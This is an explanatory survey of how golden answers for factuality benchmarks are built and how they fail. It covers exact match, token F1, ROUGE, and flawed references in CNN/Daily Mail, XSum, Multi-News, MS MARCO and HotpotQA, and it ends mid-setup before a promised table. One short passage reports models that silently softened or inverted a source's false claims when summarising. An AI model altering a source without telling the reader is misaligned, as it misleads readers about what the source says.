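# Building Golden Answers for Factuality Benchmarks in Question Answering and News Summarisation

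## What a golden answer is and what can go wrong with it

A factuality benchmark is a standard test of whether a language model's statements are true, or whether they agree with a source the model was given. The designers choose a set of questions or writing tasks and, for each one, store a text that counts as correct, called the golden answer. Researchers also call it the gold answer, the reference or the ground truth, and write it as G in formulas. The model's score comes from comparing its output with G.

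Golden answers take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to establish what is true and write it down for hundreds or thousands of items. Many designers therefore take them from a source dataset, meaning an existing collection of questions, answers and documents. *UFO* (Huang, Dou and colleagues, 2024) used six such datasets, the oldest from 2015, to test long chatbot outputs. It joined their short answers and documents into longer golden answers.

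### From question to score

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four benchmarks from Google, one of which shows the usual procedure in a simple form. That benchmark has 2,104 short questions that a model must answer from memory. One is "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song", with the golden answer "Tommy Morgan". The tested model receives only the question and writes its output. A second language model, called an LLM judge, then reads the question, the output and the golden answer, and grades the output as correct, incorrect, not attempted or unknown. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades each output three times, and the benchmark averages the grades. The main score is accuracy, the percentage of correct outputs.

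Even with every golden answer fixed, the choice of metric can change the models' ranking. OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of these questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for o3. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 answered 64.3% correctly and o3 answered 58.2%.

Benchmarks that borrow from the older datasets mostly set one of three tasks. In open-domain question answering, the model receives only a question. In retrieval question answering, it also receives documents or has to find them with a search tool. In the news task, it summarises an article or writes a short text about a reported event.

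One dataset can serve more than one of these tasks. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. *AB-RAG* (2026) used it in two forms: with about ten candidate passages attached to each question, and with a shared pool of 4,963 passages in which the system had to find the right two. *Evaluate-as-Action* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, matched HotpotQA's golden answer on 14.9% of questions from memory alone and on 25.5% after a single search of Wikipedia. The questions and golden answers were the same in both runs, so a HotpotQA score is hard to interpret without knowing which documents the model could use.

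### Human answers, documents and the meaning of "factual"

Golden answers are made from two main kinds of material. Human-written evidence is an answer or summary that people wrote or marked for a dataset. A reference document is a source text that comes with a dataset item, such as a Wikipedia paragraph, a web passage or a news article. Huang and colleagues keep the two apart because a dataset may offer only one of them and because both cost money to collect. A person's answer gives the fact that the question is about but can contain that person's mistakes, whereas a document may lack the fact and usually contains many others that are not needed to answer the question.

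"Factual" has two meanings as well. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) separates factuality errors, which contradict established knowledge (such as placing the Eiffel Tower in London), from faithfulness errors, which depart from a supplied text, for example by adding an unsupported claim to a summary. A true statement is usually also faithful, but it may not be when the supplied text is wrong. Suppose a news article reports that a flood killed 12 people, and the official count later rises to 15. A summary that repeats the figure 12 is faithful to the article but false, and changing the figure to 15 would make the summary true but unfaithful.

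*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes language models that sometimes softened or inverted a source's false claim when summarising it, without telling the reader. Such a summary would score well if graded for truth but poorly if graded for agreement with the source. A designer who turns a news article or its summary into a golden answer is testing agreement with that article, perhaps without intending to.

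### Exact match, token F1 and ROUGE

A reference-based metric is a score that a program or a model computes by comparing an output with a golden answer. Two such metrics dominate for short answers (a few words). *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) defined both for a reading test of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and later benchmarks have largely kept its definitions.

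Exact match is 1 if the output and the golden answer are the same string after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. *BOS Summary* (2026) lists the usual normalisation steps: convert everything to lower case, delete punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and reduce repeated spaces to one.

Token F1 gives an output partial credit for the words it shares with the golden answer. Precision P is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the output. Recall R is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the golden answer. The score is F1 = 2PR/(P+R), which is high only if both P and R are high. If a question has several golden answers, the program compares the output with each and keeps the highest score.

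Take the question "On what date did Apollo 11 land on the Moon?" with the golden answer "20 July 1969".

| Output | Is it right? | Exact match | P | R | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 1969 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| July 20th, 1969 | yes | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 20 July 1968 | no | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| The Apollo 11 crew landed on 20 July 1969 | yes | 0 | 3/8 | 1 | 0.55 |

The correct paraphrase in the second row fails exact match because normalisation does not turn "20th" into "20" or reorder the words. Its token F1 is 0.67, the same as that of the answer with the wrong year. The full sentence is also correct, but its F1 is lower than the wrong answer's because every extra word reduces precision.

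Cases like these are common in practice. *Quasar* (2017), an early question-answering benchmark, reports that human testers lost credit for typing "0" where the golden answer was "zero". On SQuAD, people reached only 77.0% exact match, and Rajpurkar and colleagues attributed most of the shortfall to differences in wording. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) asked raters to compare SQuAD outputs that had failed exact match with the golden answers. The raters accepted 55% of the pairs, judging that the output gave at least the same information as the golden answer, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading added. The paper also shows the opposite error, where a wrong answer scores well. For a question about two classes of computational problems, the golden answer was "NP is not equal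 to co-NP". The output "P is not equal to NP" makes a different claim and is wrong, but its token F1 was 0.84.

Both metrics are still in use. Shu and colleagues report exact match on seven benchmarks and use token F1 as the training reward, so the wording of old golden answers can influence how a new model learns to write. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule for some of its models, checking only whether the correct answer occurs in the first 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the output. That rule would accept the full sentence about Apollo 11 but reject "July 20th, 1969". The paper uses an LLM judge for its other models.

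Summaries are too long for exact match, so the standard score for them is ROUGE, a family of overlap measures that Lin designed in *ROUGE* (2004) to compare machine summaries with human ones. ROUGE-N is a form of recall. It is the fraction of sequences of N consecutive words in the golden summary that also occur in the output. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

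In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one of the reference's three word pairs, "the gunman", so both get a ROUGE-2 of 1/3, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L does better, scoring the first 0.75 and the second 0.5. If the reversed sentence had "killed" in place of "kill", it would contain every word of the reference and get a perfect ROUGE-1. Lin checked the scores against human ratings of how much of a reference summary's content each machine summary covered. Coverage is a reasonable goal for a summary, but a high coverage score is weak evidence that the summary is accurate.

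### Five ways a golden answer can fail

So far the golden answer has been sound, and any unfairness came from the comparison. The golden answer can also be flawed, as in the invented examples in this table.

| Failure | Question | Golden answer | The fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney | The capital is Canberra. |
| Outdated | How many member states does the European Union have? | 28 | This was right in 2018. The United Kingdom left in 2020. |
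| Incomplete | Name a moon of Mars. | Phobos | Deimos is equally correct. |
| Ambiguous | Which river does Cambridge stand on? | The Cam | Cambridge, Massachusetts, stands on the Charles. |
| Not supported by its own document | When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open? | 1932 | The date is right, but the supplied passage covers only the bridge's designers. |

A golden answer is incomplete when the question is clear but has more correct answers than the dataset lists. An item is ambiguous when its question has more than one reasonable reading and the golden answer fits only one of them. In both cases, a model can answer correctly and still be marked wrong.

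Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, found instances of the first four. They inspected more than 1,000 items from 16 datasets whose answers come from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. One dataset gives "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. It also names Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru, and asks what George Wilson does for a living without indicating which George Wilson. On average they judged only 57% of the items correct. They drew 60 items from most of the datasets, so the rate for any one of those could be off by about 12 percentage points either way. The 57% figure also doesn't apply to HotpotQA or news summaries, whose makers collected their answers differently.

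Lack of support is harder to notice, because a golden answer may look fine until someone compares it with its source. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an example from a benchmark of tax calculations. The model's instructions set a minimum of zero for one line of the form, but the program that generated the golden answers omitted it, so a model could lose marks for following its instructions. When the auditors restored the minimum, 27 of the 300 golden answers changed.

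How much a fault in a golden answer matters depends on what the benchmark is for. The 1932 date for the bridge does no harm in a test of world knowledge, but it is a serious defect in a test of agreement with the document, because a careful model would answer that the passage gives no opening date. A golden answer that faithfully repeats a document's mistake is a serious defect in a test of world knowledge but does no harm in a test of agreement with the document.

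Faulty golden answers also lower the score that a fully correct model can get. If 10 golden answers out of 100 are wrong, a model that gets everything right scores 90, and only a model that reproduces the mistakes can score 100. A low score may therefore not be the model's fault. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into model errors, grader errors (the comparison rejects a right answer) and benchmark errors (the question or the golden answer is defective). The "July 20th, 1969" example is a grader error, and the "Sydney" example is a benchmark error. *AutoVerifier* (2026) reviews 80 disputed grades using finer categories, including underspecified golden answers, several valid answers, and golden answers that are probably wrong.

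Designers can catch many of these faults before release. For the part of FACTS that tests web search, Cheng and colleagues had three people check each item. They kept it only if all three found the answer correct, found no other correct answer, and did not expect the answer to change within five years. For the questions that models answer from memory, they also required a Wikipedia page that confirms the answer. These checks address all five failures, though not perfectly. In one published item, the golden answer for the boxer Cristian Mijares's record is 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws, which would be out of date if he fought again.

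### Why reuse carries the faults along

When benchmark designers copy an item from a source dataset, they also copy its golden answer as it stood on the day of collection. Any error in that answer carries over unless they check it again. A benchmark from 2024 may contain answers written in 2016, and later corrections to the source dataset do not reach existing copies.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced this process in seven benchmarks by looking for items on which the stronger of 114 models tended to choose a different answer from the official one. Some of these items contained mistakes carried over unchanged from GSM8K, an earlier set of school mathematics problems. Sometimes one mistake reappeared in many generated variants of the same item. The benchmarks consisted of multiple-choice questions and comparisons between pairs of responses,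 but the mechanism does not depend on those formats. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in question answering. They judged 52% of their sample from the WebQSP dataset correct, and 49.3% of their sample from CWQ, which was built from WebQSP and has many of the same flaws.

Reuse can also create faults that the source dataset did not have. Suppose a worker reads an article about a football club and writes the question "In what year did the team win its first title?" The question is clear alongside the article, but if a benchmark reuses it without the article, it becomes ambiguous because readers can't tell which team is meant.

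Longer outputs cause a related problem. A three-word golden answer is complete if the model only has to supply three words, but Huang and colleagues asked models for detailed answers to questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches with short answers. ChatGPT's outputs averaged about 398 tokens and contained between five and six checkable facts each. A short golden answer that covers one of those facts can't be used to check the others.

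## News highlights used as reference summaries, from 2015

The best-known English reference summaries, which serve as golden answers for summarisation, come from news websites. Journalists and editors wrote them for the sites' readers, and researchers later collected them in bulk.

### How bullet points became golden answers

In 2015 Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to train neural networks to answer questions about a text, but the existing question sets had only hundreds of examples. For their paper *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, they found more examples on the websites of CNN and the Daily Mail, which published a few bullet points with each article to summarise parts of it. They collected about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles, the oldest from 2007.

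A program then turned each bullet point into questions by hiding one name at a time, and the hidden name was the golden answer. For example, the golden answer to "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says" was Oisin Tymon. This produced about 1.4 million questions without anyone writing them by hand.

A model could guess some answers without reading the article. For example, the word missing from "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" is almost certainly "cancer". The program therefore replaced every name with a code such as "ent193" and reshuffled the codes each time a model loaded the question. It also discarded questions whose answer did not occur in the article. The resulting questions tested whether a model's answer agreed with the article, and each had a single name as its golden answer.

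Many of the questions still seem to have been faulty. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) analysed a small sample by hand and built simple systems that answered 73.6% of the CNN questions and 76.6% of the Daily Mail questions correctly. They believed these scores were close to the highest achievable.

In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) adapted the dataset for summarisation with a small change to the collection program. The new version kept all of an article's bullet points in their original order and treated them as one summary of several sentences, producing 311,672 pairs of articles and summaries. The 2015 program had at least checked that the hidden name occurred in the article. Nallapati and colleagues describe no similar check on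 the restored bullet points, so unsupported claims could enter the golden answers.

### XSum and Multi-News

News articles usually put the main points first, so copying the opening sentences is a good strategy. The first four sentences of a Daily Mail article score about 41 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built the XSum dataset so that copying would fail. They collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, each opening with an introductory sentence typically written by the article's author. They used that sentence as the reference summary and gave models the rest of the article. On XSum, copying the first remaining sentence scores only about 16 on ROUGE-1.

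Taking the opening sentence as the summary also removed information from the article. In the dataset's own example, that sentence reports that a light aircraft killed a man and a child when it made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The remaining text begins with the authorities saying where "the incident" took place, because the journalist assumed that readers already knew what had happened. *XL-Sum* (2021), a dataset of BBC articles in 44 languages, reports that the first line of many articles held the author's name or the date of the last update, so its designers looked for a bold paragraph near the top instead.

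Fabbri, Li and colleagues (2019) built *Multi-News* from Newser, a website whose editors write digests of stories from other outlets. Each digest links to the articles it cites, so the team could collect the sources along with the summary. The dataset has 56,216 digests, each with two to ten source articles, and just over half of the training examples have only two. One digest covers the arrest of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief. It includes both the American extradition request and the Chinese government's response, which appear in separate source extracts printed with it. Someone who checked the digest against a single article would find true statements that the article does not support.

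| Dataset | Text used as the reference | Who wrote it, and for whom | Pairs | Average source length (words) | Average reference length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Bullet points | Staff of the two sites, for readers of the article | 311,672 | 766 | 53 |
| XSum | Opening sentence | Usually the article's author, for BBC readers starting the article | 226,711 | 431 | 23 |
| Multi-News | Digest of several articles | Newser's editors, for Newser's readers | 56,216 | 2,103 in total | 264 |

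About 36% of the words in XSum's reference summaries do not occur in the article, compared with about 17% for CNN and the Daily Mail and 18% for Multi-News. These figures are only a rough warning sign of unsupported claims, since a faithful paraphrase also uses new words. To find such claims, someone has to compare the summary with the article.

### Unsupported content in XSum's references

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, carried out such a check. They drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and took five summaries of each, namely the BBC reference and the outputs of four models. Three trained annotators read every summary with its article and marked any words that the article did not support. They labelled each marked passage as one of two types:

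- **Extrinsic:** the summary adds information from outside the article.
- **Intrinsic:** the summary misuses information that is in the article. One model called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", although the article presented him as a likely candidate for the job.

The researchers counted a summary as containing unsupported content only if all three annotators marked at least one word of it. Even by this strict rule, 76.9% of the references did. Of all the references, 73.1% had extrinsic additions and 7.4% had intrinsic errors, and some had both. The four models' rates ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%, so unsupported content was about as common in the golden answers as in the outputs they were meant to grade.

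A hand check by Tejaswin and colleagues found similar problems in XSum and a dataset that uses headlines as summaries. About half of the samples were incomplete or mentioned things that did not appear in the rest of the article, according to *The State and Fate of Summarization Datasets* (Dahan and Stanovsky, 2024).

The high rate of unsupported content in XSum's reference summaries comes mostly from how the dataset was built, and it is weak evidence about the BBC's accuracy. The published article included its opening sentence, so it trivially supported that sentence. The sentence became unsupported when the dataset's designers removed it from the article to use as the summary.

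### True additions and false statements

The reference for the article about Khan and his rival Zac Goldsmith gives the year of the London mayoral election as 2016, which is correct but not in the article. The 76.9% figure covers true additions like this one as well as false statements.

Maynez and colleagues ran a second test to separate them, in which annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google Search. But they tested only the models' summaries and presumed that the references were factual. This is reasonable for professional journalism, but it means the study has no figure for how many references contain a false statement.

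More than 90% of the unsupported additions by BERTS2S, the best of the four models, were wrong. Journalists usually know the years and first names they add, but a model trained to imitate them learns to add such details whether or not they are correct. The training data can't fully explain the models' errors, because intrinsic errors were also two to three times as common in the models' summaries as in the references.

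Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that improve the summary and agree with background knowledge, as when a sports report explains the context of a match. Others want a summary to contain only what its source supports. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) labels each named entity in XSum summaries written by the model BART as supported, unsupported but true, unsupported and false, or a misuse of something in the article. A benchmark designer can use such labels to choose which cases to penalise. This isn't possible with a plain reference summary, because ROUGE gives the same credit for matching an unsupported detail such as "2016" as for matching a word that the article supports.

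### Original references against newly written ones

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had readers rate the reference summaries rather than assuming they were correct. They sampled 100 articles each from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, and collected summaries from ten large language models and two older models trained on the datasets. Three crowd workers rated each summary, including the original references. For faithfulness, they judged whether the article supported the summary, and their yes-or-no answers were averaged to a score between 0 and 1. They rated coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

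The table gives the ratings for the references, one of the older models (Pegasus), and Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Instruct Davinci was given no example summaries. The last row shows how closely ROUGE-L's ranking of the systems matched the raters' ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

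| | CNN/Daily Mail: faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance | XSum: faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| ROUGE-L's agreement with raters (tau) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.72 | −0.27 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

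Most systems scored higher than the references they were supposed to match. XSum's references read well but often contained claims that the source articles didn't support. CNN/Daily Mail's references were mostly supported, but they were bullet points and read badly as continuous prose.

To measure human performance on the same task, the researchers hired six freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each dataset. Three writers summarised each article in around 50 words, at $4 per summary. Crowd workers then rated 100 of the new summaries, which averaged 0.93 for faithfulness, compared with 0.64 for the original references, and 4.26 for relevance, compared with 3.45. Some of the improvement on XSum probably comes from giving the writers the full BBC articles, with the opening sentence still in place.

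The new summaries were roughly level with Instruct Davinci's, which scored 0.98 for faithfulness and 4.40 for relevance. The original references had therefore made people look worse at summarising than they are. They also made models worse at summarising. Instruct Davinci's faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77 when the researchers showed it five XSum references as examples.

### What weak references did to the metrics

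On XSum, systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to have lower faithfulness ratings (tau = −0.27). This is likely because ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary resembles the reference. Pegasus had learned from XSum to write in the style of a BBC opening sentence, including unsupported details, whereas Instruct Davinci mostly kept to the source article. Pegasus scored higher on ROUGE-L but was less faithful.

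Agreement was better where the references were better. ROUGE-L's correlation reached 0.72 for relevance on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.71 for coherence on XSum, the qualities on which each dataset's references scored highest on the five-point scales. Four other metrics, including some that compare meanings instead of words, followed much the same pattern. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed ROUGE-L on XSum with the freelance summaries as references, its correlation with faithfulness became clearly positive. They call this an initial study, and it covered one metric on a small set of articles, but it suggests that the references caused much of the poor agreement.

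A designer can also compare the summary directly with the article, without a reference. Maynez and colleagues tried this with an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. Its scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at 0.43, compared with 0.16 for ROUGE-L. But a system can get a perfect entailment score by copying any sentence from the article, however unimportant. The researchers therefore recommend combining such a score with a reference-based metric, which at least rewards covering the right material.

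### Why one summary cannot list every correct fact

Even a reference with no unsupported content would be incomplete. A CNN/Daily Mail summary is about one-fourteenth as long as its article, so its writer has to leave out most of the facts, and another careful writer would leave out different ones.

One article in Zhang and colleagues' study is about a Hermès handbag that costs £140,000. The original bullet points call the bag exclusive and a good investment, and name Kim Kardashian and Victoria Beckham as fans of the brand, but omit the price. The freelance writer mentioned the price and the bag's rubies, and referred to celebrities without naming them. When scored against the original bullet points, a summary that correctly includes the price gets no credit for it and loses some precision for the extra words.

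*References Matter* (2025) measures how much this affects scores, using 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, each with ten additional summaries written by crowd workers. When each human summary was scored against the others for the same article, the average ROUGE-L was only 28.5 out of 100. The ROUGE-1 gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring human summary of an article averaged about 35 points, while the gap between the best and worst model was under 20.

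The models' ranking was also unstable. When the researchers repeatedly picked one reference per article at random and ranked the models by ROUGE, the rankings correlated only very weakly to moderately with one another. Most summarisation datasets have only one reference per article, but ROUGE needed between five and ten to be as stable as BERTScore, a metric based on word meanings, was with one.

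A fact missing from a reference summary is therefore not an error, and a low overlap score may only mean that the model chose other facts. Readers also differ in which summaries they prefer. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to choose between the freelance summaries and Instruct Davinci's, the two did equally well overall, but individual readers agreed with one another little more than chance would predict.

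### The case for keeping the references

The main argument for the news datasets is their size. Dahan and Stanovsky surveyed 133 summarisation datasets and found that those with annotator-written summaries were on average less than a tenth the size of those collected automatically. Neural networks in 2015 needed hundreds of thousands of examples, and no research group could have paid for that many summaries.

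A second advantage is that journalists and editors, who summarise for a living, wrote the highlights for real readers instead of following a researcher's instructions. Dahan and Stanovsky class the CNN/Daily Mail highlights as natural summaries, meaning their writers intended them as summaries. By contrast, 43% of the datasets in the survey use texts written for another purpose, such as headlines or the abstracts of scientific papers.

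Both arguments are stronger for training than for testing. At $4 a summary, replacing all 311,672 CNN/Daily Mail references would cost about $1.25 million, but replacing only the 11,487 in the test set would cost about $46,000. Factuality benchmarks often need far fewer references. For UFO, where models write news text from generated titles, Huang and colleagues took 200 items from each news dataset, and new summaries for 200 articles would cost $800. The remaining advantage of the old references is that new scores can be compared with a decade of earlier results on the same test set.

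### Current practice, 2025–2026

The original references are still widely used. *References Matter* found ROUGE in 79% of the recent summarisation papers it surveyed. *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) evaluates its models on XSum and CNN/Daily Mail after removing duplicates, empty entries and very short texts. These filters would not remove a fluent reference that its article does not support. *Bridging the Data Gap* (2026) bases a Hindi dataset on XSum, which could carry the unsupported details into the new dataset.

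Some researchers replace the references with machine-written ones. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) does this because the originals are of poor quality and a large model can write hundreds of summaries in a few hours. *References Matter* warns that using language models' summaries as references may introduce new biases, because they vary less than people's. Other researchers use no references. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), an LLM judge reads the CNN/Daily Mail article and grades the summary from 0 to 5 on faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. Grading faithfulness and coverage separately avoids treating an omitted fact as a false one, but the evaluation then depends entirely on the judge.

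The most detailed recent work on support labels is *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, January 2026), which describes a method called QASemConsistency. A program breaks a summary into short question-and-answer pairs, each expressing a single relation. Annotators then decide whether the source supports each pair, and the summary's score is the share of supported pairs.

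One XSum article reports that a man with measles had died, that the cause of death was still unknown and that an inquest would open on Tuesday. A model's summary said that he had died of measles and that the inquest had already opened. The article supports seven of the 12 question-answer pairs shown for this summary, including "Who died? A man" but not "How did someone die? From measles". A method that checks whole claims would reject "the man died of measles" without showing which part is wrong.

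Cattan and colleagues collected labels for 3,098 pairs, of which 693 come from 74 machine-written summaries of XSum articles. Three annotators judged each pair, and their agreement on the news summaries was 0.72 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Earlier annotators, who marked individual unsupported words in the collection these summaries came from, reached only 0.35. When readers compared 37 pairs of summaries for consistency with the article, their preferences correlated at 0.73 with the differences in the new scores, compared with 0.11 for the word-level labels.

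Automating the labels is harder. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached 75.7% balanced accuracy on the news summaries, where guessing would give 50%, though newer models may well do better. The labels also show only whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true, because the instructions barred annotators from searching the web to verify it.

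## Answers written from supplied documents: MS MARCO and HotpotQA, 2016–2018

Researchers recruited people to write golden answers for MS MARCO (2016) and HotpotQA (2018), whereas for news summarisation they collected summaries that journalists had written for the public. The recruited workers answered only from a few supplied passages, so the answers came with reference documents, and the choice of passages affected what counted as correct.

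### MS MARCO's queries, passages and answers

Nguyen, Rosenberg and colleagues (2016) built *MS MARCO* from real users' questions because they had found that crowd workers who write questions about a given text ask different things from search engine users. They took anonymised queries from Microsoft's Bing and used a classifier to keep those that sought an answer rather than a particular website. For each query, a retrieval system picked about ten passages from web pages. An annotator read them and either wrote an answer or reported that the passages did not contain one. The first release had 100,000 queries, a million passages and links to more than 200,000 web documents.

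MS MARCO's annotators could use their own words, and the instructions encouraged complete sentences. Just over half of the queries (52.6%) asked for a description rather than a name, number or place, so two annotators could easily give equally good answers in different words. The dataset therefore has several golden answers for some queries.

The extra answers affected the scores. Nguyen and colleagues compared a neural model's outputs with the best-matching supplied passages, using only queries with several golden answers. On BLEU, a word-overlap score, the model scored 0.340 and the passages 0.359. The gap was much wider on a variant of BLEU that accounts for agreement among the golden answers, where the model scored 0.341 and the passages 0.453.

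Some queries required inference as well as reading. One user asked "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in canada", referring to Ontario's student aid programme. A supplied passage limits the aid to citizens, permanent residents and protected persons. Nguyen and colleagues note that a model must understand that newcomers usually don't belong to these groups, and that even their annotators found such inferences hard. But a permanent resident who arrived last month would meet the condition, so a plain "no" would be wrong for some newcomers.

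### What the "selected passage" label means

Each MS MARCO passage has an "is_selected" label of 1 or 0. According to a 2018 revision of the paper, the annotator who wrote the answer gave a 1 to each passage they had used. If the annotator found no answer, every passage got a 0. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are incomplete, so a passage marked 0 may also contain the answer.

One query in *ms marco*, Hugging Face's online copy of the dataset, is "what is rba". The annotator selected one of ten supplied passages, and the golden answer describes Results-Based Accountability, "a disciplined way of thinking and taking action". Another of the ten is about a bribery scandal at subsidiaries of the RBA, Australia's central bank. A model that answered "the Reserve Bank of Australia" would give a common meaning of the abbreviation, and one that a supplied passage uses, but its answer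 would not match the golden one.

This matters for benchmarks such as UFO, which later combined the dataset's answers with its documents. A designer who keeps only the selected passages may discard text that supports a correct output. Keeping all ten passages avoids this but adds text that the annotator did not use and that may be about something else.

The label also does not guarantee that the answer is true. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately chose ordinary web text, which they describe as noisy and sometimes contradictory, and the annotators used only the supplied passages. The team regularly audited the answers for accuracy. However, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues point out in *Natural Questions* that the team published no figures on annotation quality and did not discuss how much annotators' answers varied. Checking an answer against its original web page may not help, since the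 page may have changed after the retrieval system copied the passage.

### How HotpotQA's questions came from linked paragraphs

For *HOTPOTQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) wanted questions that require facts from more than one document. In a pilot study, they gave crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but most sets did not allow a meaningful question that connected the paragraphs. The researchers therefore used Wikipedia's links to find related paragraphs.

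Yang and colleagues downloaded the English Wikipedia of 1 October 2017 and extracted the links in every article's opening paragraph. If one article's opening paragraph linked to another article, the two opening paragraphs became a candidate pair. The paper's example is a question about when Radiohead's singer and songwriter was born. A reader has to learn from one paragraph that this is Thom Yorke, then find his birthday in the other. The researchers call Yorke the bridge entity because he connects the two paragraphs.

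Many links led to poor pairs. For example, many articles link to a country's page but have little else to do with that country, and workers struggled with technical subjects such as the internet protocol IPv4. The researchers therefore went through 591 categories of popular pages, tested sample pairs by hand, and kept the categories that tended to allow good questions.

For about a quarter of the questions, a program instead drew two entries from one of 42 lists of similar things, and the worker wrote a question comparing them, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant had played for more NBA teams.

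The workers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read a pair of paragraphs, wrote a question that needed both, gave the answer, and marked the sentences that led to it, called supporting facts. The researchers paid bonuses based on how many items a worker produced, which rewarded speed more directly than care.

In one item, the paragraphs are about the album *Return to Olympus* and the band Mother Love Bone. The question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member "who died just before the release of 'Apple'". According to the Mother Love Bone paragraph, frontman Andrew Wood died days before the album was due. The other paragraph describes Wood as the lead singer of Malfunkshun, which is the golden answer. The worker marked five supporting facts across the two paragraphs.

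### The filter that kept hard questions for testing

The workers produced 112,779 valid items. Yang and colleagues first looked for questions that could be answered from one paragraph. They sampled about three to ten questions from each of the most active workers, who had written more than 70% of the data. If nearly all of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they moved all of that worker's questions to an easy training set, which ended up with 18,089 items.

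Next, they split the remaining items into parts and tested a question-answering model on each part after training it on the others. The model answered 60% of the items correctly with high confidence, and these 56,814 items became the medium training set. They classed the other 37,876 as hard, used 15,661 of these for training, and divided the rest into a development set and two test sets, each with 7,405 items.

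A filter like this could also concentrate faulty items in the test sets, because a model will usually fail a question whose golden answer is wrong. The paper's hand checks are too small to show whether this happened. Yang and colleagues checked 100 questions from the development and test sets and 100 from the medium and hard training sets, and judged 2% of each sample unanswerable. These questions still have golden answers, so a model that correctly declined to answer them would lose credit.

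### Two gold paragraphs among eight distractors

In HotpotQA's distractor setting, a model receives ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the "gold" paragraphs that the worker read. The other eight, called distractors, are results from a word-matching search on the question. They tend to share names and phrases with the question, so the model can't find the gold paragraphs by topic alone.

In the full wiki setting, the model instead has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, of which there are more than five million. Each setting has its own test set, because the ten paragraphs supplied with a distractor item would reveal where the answer is. The researchers' own model reached a token F1 of 59.0 with distractors and 34.4 on the full wiki.

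Most of that drop came from the difficulty of finding the right paragraphs. On the development set, the model's F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4 for bridge questions, but only from 55.1 to 50.7 for comparison questions. A comparison question usually names both of its subjects, so a system can search for them directly. The Mother Love Bone question names neither Wood nor *Return to Olympus*, so a system has to find the first paragraph before it can search for the second.

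### Scoring the supporting facts

Systems can submit supporting facts along with their answers. HotpotQA scores these with the same formulas as token F1, counting sentences instead of words. It also has a joint score, in which the precision of the answer is multiplied by the precision of the supporting facts, and likewise for recall:

P(joint) = P(answer) × P(facts)

R(joint) = R(answer) × R(facts)

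Joint F1 = 2 × P(joint) × R(joint) / (P(joint) + R(joint))

If the answer is exactly right, the joint F1 equals the F1 of the supporting facts. The table shows this for four possible outputs for the Mother Love Bone question, all with the correct answer "Malfunkshun".

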